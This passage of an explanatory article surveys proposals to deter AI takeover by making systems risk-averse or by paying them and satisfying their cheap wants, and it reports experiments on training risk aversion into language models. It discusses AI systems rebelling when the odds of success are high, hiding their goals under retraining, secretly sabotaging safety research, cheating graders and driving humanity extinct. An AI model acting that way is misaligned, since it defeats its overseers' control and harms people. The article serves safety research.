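An extremely powerful system might well be that confident, so Forethought aims the proposal mainly at earlier, weaker systems, which developers could pay to reveal their goals or help align their successors. For example, they could give a system money to spend freely and see whether it buys paperclips.

An AI system also has reasons to doubt that it will be paid. Its developers control nearly everything it sees, and both they and users may make it fake offers. Forethought's main remedy is to keep paying real money, during and after training, so that the system can find evidence of a long record of kept promises. A charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AI systems' reasonable requests could also help.

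Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, which is that the agent may prefer a small, nearly certain gain from stealing to a larger, riskier one from cooperating. Suppose an agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal for a 99% chance of $10. With the risk-aversion parameter α at 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α at 0.1, even $10 brings the agent most of the way to its maximum utility, so stealing is worth 0.63 and cooperating only 0.51.

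Forethought describes an AI system that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01s), where s is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red, so its utility never exceeds 1 but has no lower limit. At 2,000 red paperclips, its utility is about −485 million. A one-in-100-million chance of that outcome lowers its expected utility by about 4.85, while any number of blue paperclips can add at most 1. The system would therefore give up a near-certainty of endless blue paperclips to avoid this tiny risk. If such an agent cared only about human welfare, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

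In the online discussion, one commenter argues that developers might sometimes learn more from a reckless AI system. If they caught it attempting a takeover that was unlikely to succeed, the commenter says, the public would find the failed attempt more convincing than a deal made in a laboratory. Thornley replies that relying on such attempts carries a real risk that one succeeds. He suggests that anyone with access to a risk-averse system could instead give it money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it obeys.

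The commenter still thinks risk-averse systems would probably be preferable, but doubts that developers would deploy a system that accepts such deals. Developers might retrain it until it refuses, and so select for a system that is better at hiding its goals. This is a serious practical problem, because an AI system that expected to be retrained in this way would have less reason to reveal anything.

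### Can developers train risk aversion?

Developers cannot safely train an AI system on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that it is equally cautious about enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution generalizes in this way using Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The training prizes were at most $100, while the largest test prizes were many orders of magnitude bigger than the world economy.

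Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option in about 2% of the astronomical gambles. Training it on examples of risk-averse answers raised this to around 70%, compared with 52% for training it on pairs of better and worse answers and 39% for adjusting its internal activity while it answered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution transfers, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperates 70% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 3% of the time.

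In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character to models instead of giving them examples of correct choices. They wrote short lists of statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", gave them to one copy of a model, and trained a second copy to respond like the first. The training used open-ended situations, not the multiple-choice gambles in the test. They did this with two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

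The Gemma models learned to match the copies that were shown the description, while the Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. But when the question took a different form, for instance with words like "likely" instead of percentages, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on the test's format. On Gemma, the direct methods did as well or better.

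The training also had side effects. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question testing whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in power-seeking.

Some leading models are already slightly risk-averse without such training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid risk when that value was $10, and roughly 15% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at $10 million. The models may be copying human attitudes to risk from their training data.

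This caution is much too weak for Forethought's purposes. With a 15% discount, an even chance of $20 million or nothing would be worth $8.5 million to a model, but only about $0.7 million to an agent with an α of 0.000001, the milder of Forethought's two examples. Zhang's and Dhoot's tests also use hypothetical choices, and a model may act differently if it could really seize power.

### Satisfying cheap wants

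The second proposal is to satisfy some of the preferences an AI system already has. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, argues that some unintended preferences take very little to satisfy. For example, a system might prefer to get a high score from whatever program grades its work. If it can get the score only by cheating, the developers have given it a reason to work against them. They could instead give it the score whenever they have not caught it doing anything dangerous.

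Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Hunger is not a noble motive, but good people feel it too, and most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Stable societies therefore try to let their members meet basic needs honestly. A hungry dog works hard for food while its trainer is watching, but is less helpful when the trainer cannot see it or when it has found a spilled bag of food. Developers face the same problem when they give AI systems work that is hard to check, such as safety research. A system that already has the score it wants may be freer to do that work properly.

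Redwood Research suggests finding a sufficient reward by experiment:

1. Choose a typical task, and a neutral outcome for when the developers catch the system misbehaving, such as no payment.
2. Choose how fully to satisfy the system, for example 99%.
3. Offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward S and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
4. Adjust S until the system is roughly indifferent between the two.
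5. Repeat this for other kinds of task, then pay S during ordinary use unless the system appears to be undermining its developers. A small bonus for good work is optional.

The choice in step 3 imitates a rebellion with a 99% chance of success. If the neutral outcome is worth nothing to the system, S is worth 99% of the best cheap outcome. A system with only cheap wants should then rebel only if it thinks its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the chance that the developers will pay. If it thinks there is a 90% chance they will pay, the threshold is about 89%. Forethought's example agent would reach the 99% level at about $461.

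The lottery may not predict behaviour in a real rebellion, because the experimenters state the odds, while a rebelling agent has to estimate its own chance of success. Mallen points out that current AI systems often seem overconfident. Some wants are also harder to satisfy than they look. A system might want a high score because it expects high-scoring systems to gain influence, in which case a score that brings no influence will not satisfy it.

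Mallen tried a version of the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, offering donations to charity. The model said it had no preferences of the relevant kind. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a guaranteed $50 donation, and in the other it declined to choose. In one trial, the guaranteed option also could not be worse than the gamble. Two trials reveal very little about the model's preferences, but they show that getting an AI system to reveal its preferences may be the hardest step.

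### What remains after the cheap wants

Satisfying an AI system's modest wants could leave its behaviour dominated by more ambitious ones. Mallen imagines a system whose unintended motives are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, almost everything the system still has to gain comes from the ambitious ones. This resembles the earlier objection that an agent with one insatiable preference can devote all its spare resources to it. Mallen similarly argues that well-fed citizens who fundamentally oppose a regime have more time to organise against it.

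Satisfying an AI system's easily satisfied wants discourages open rebellion. Suppose those wants are worth 90 points to the system and control of the world another 10. If the developers give it nothing, it has nothing to lose by trying to seize power. If they reliably give it the 90 points, it will not risk them for 100 unless its chance of success is above 90%. But it may still secretly sabotage safety research if it is sure that nobody will notice. Before using this method, developers would need evidence that the system has few ambitious wants, which is harder to get than evidence that it has some easily satisfied ones.

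A satisfied system might also do less work. More training could restore its effort, but might cause "hedonic adaptation", where the old reward no longer satisfies it. A moving set point causes the same problem.

A system's wants may not stay easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses systems that want to do well by the standards of their training. It warns that more ambitious motives may replace these wants, and that such systems may do well only on work that people can easily check.

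### Levelling off is enough

Neither proposal depends on an inverted U. In Forethought's calculation, successful rebellion is worth at most 1 because the utility function has a ceiling. If the function instead rose to 1 and then fell, too much wealth would be bad for the agent, but after a successful takeover it could keep the best amount and leave the rest. Successful rebellion would still be worth 1, and the necessary payment would depend only on how quickly the function rose. Redwood's method requires a reward that satisfies the system almost completely, whether or not a larger reward would do harm.

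Evidence that selenium becomes toxic or that panic impairs performance therefore does not support either proposal. Human attitudes to risk are more relevant. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* describes most people as at least moderately risk-averse, and Forethought suggests that this is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. But almost nobody could succeed. If the world were worth $500 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of owning it would be worth $500,000 on average, which is less than many people earn in a lifetime. So even someone indifferent to risk might prefer an ordinary career to attempting a takeover.

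Human risk aversion is also better evidence for diminishing returns than for a ceiling. Forethought acknowledges that its utility function is a bad model of human preferences, and the research on income found no clear point at which more money stops improving people's lives. Hunger is a closer precedent for Redwood's proposal, because an ordinary meal satisfies it for a while. An agent can therefore have a strong want that takes little to satisfy, but developers would have to test whether an AI system's desire for a high score works the same way.
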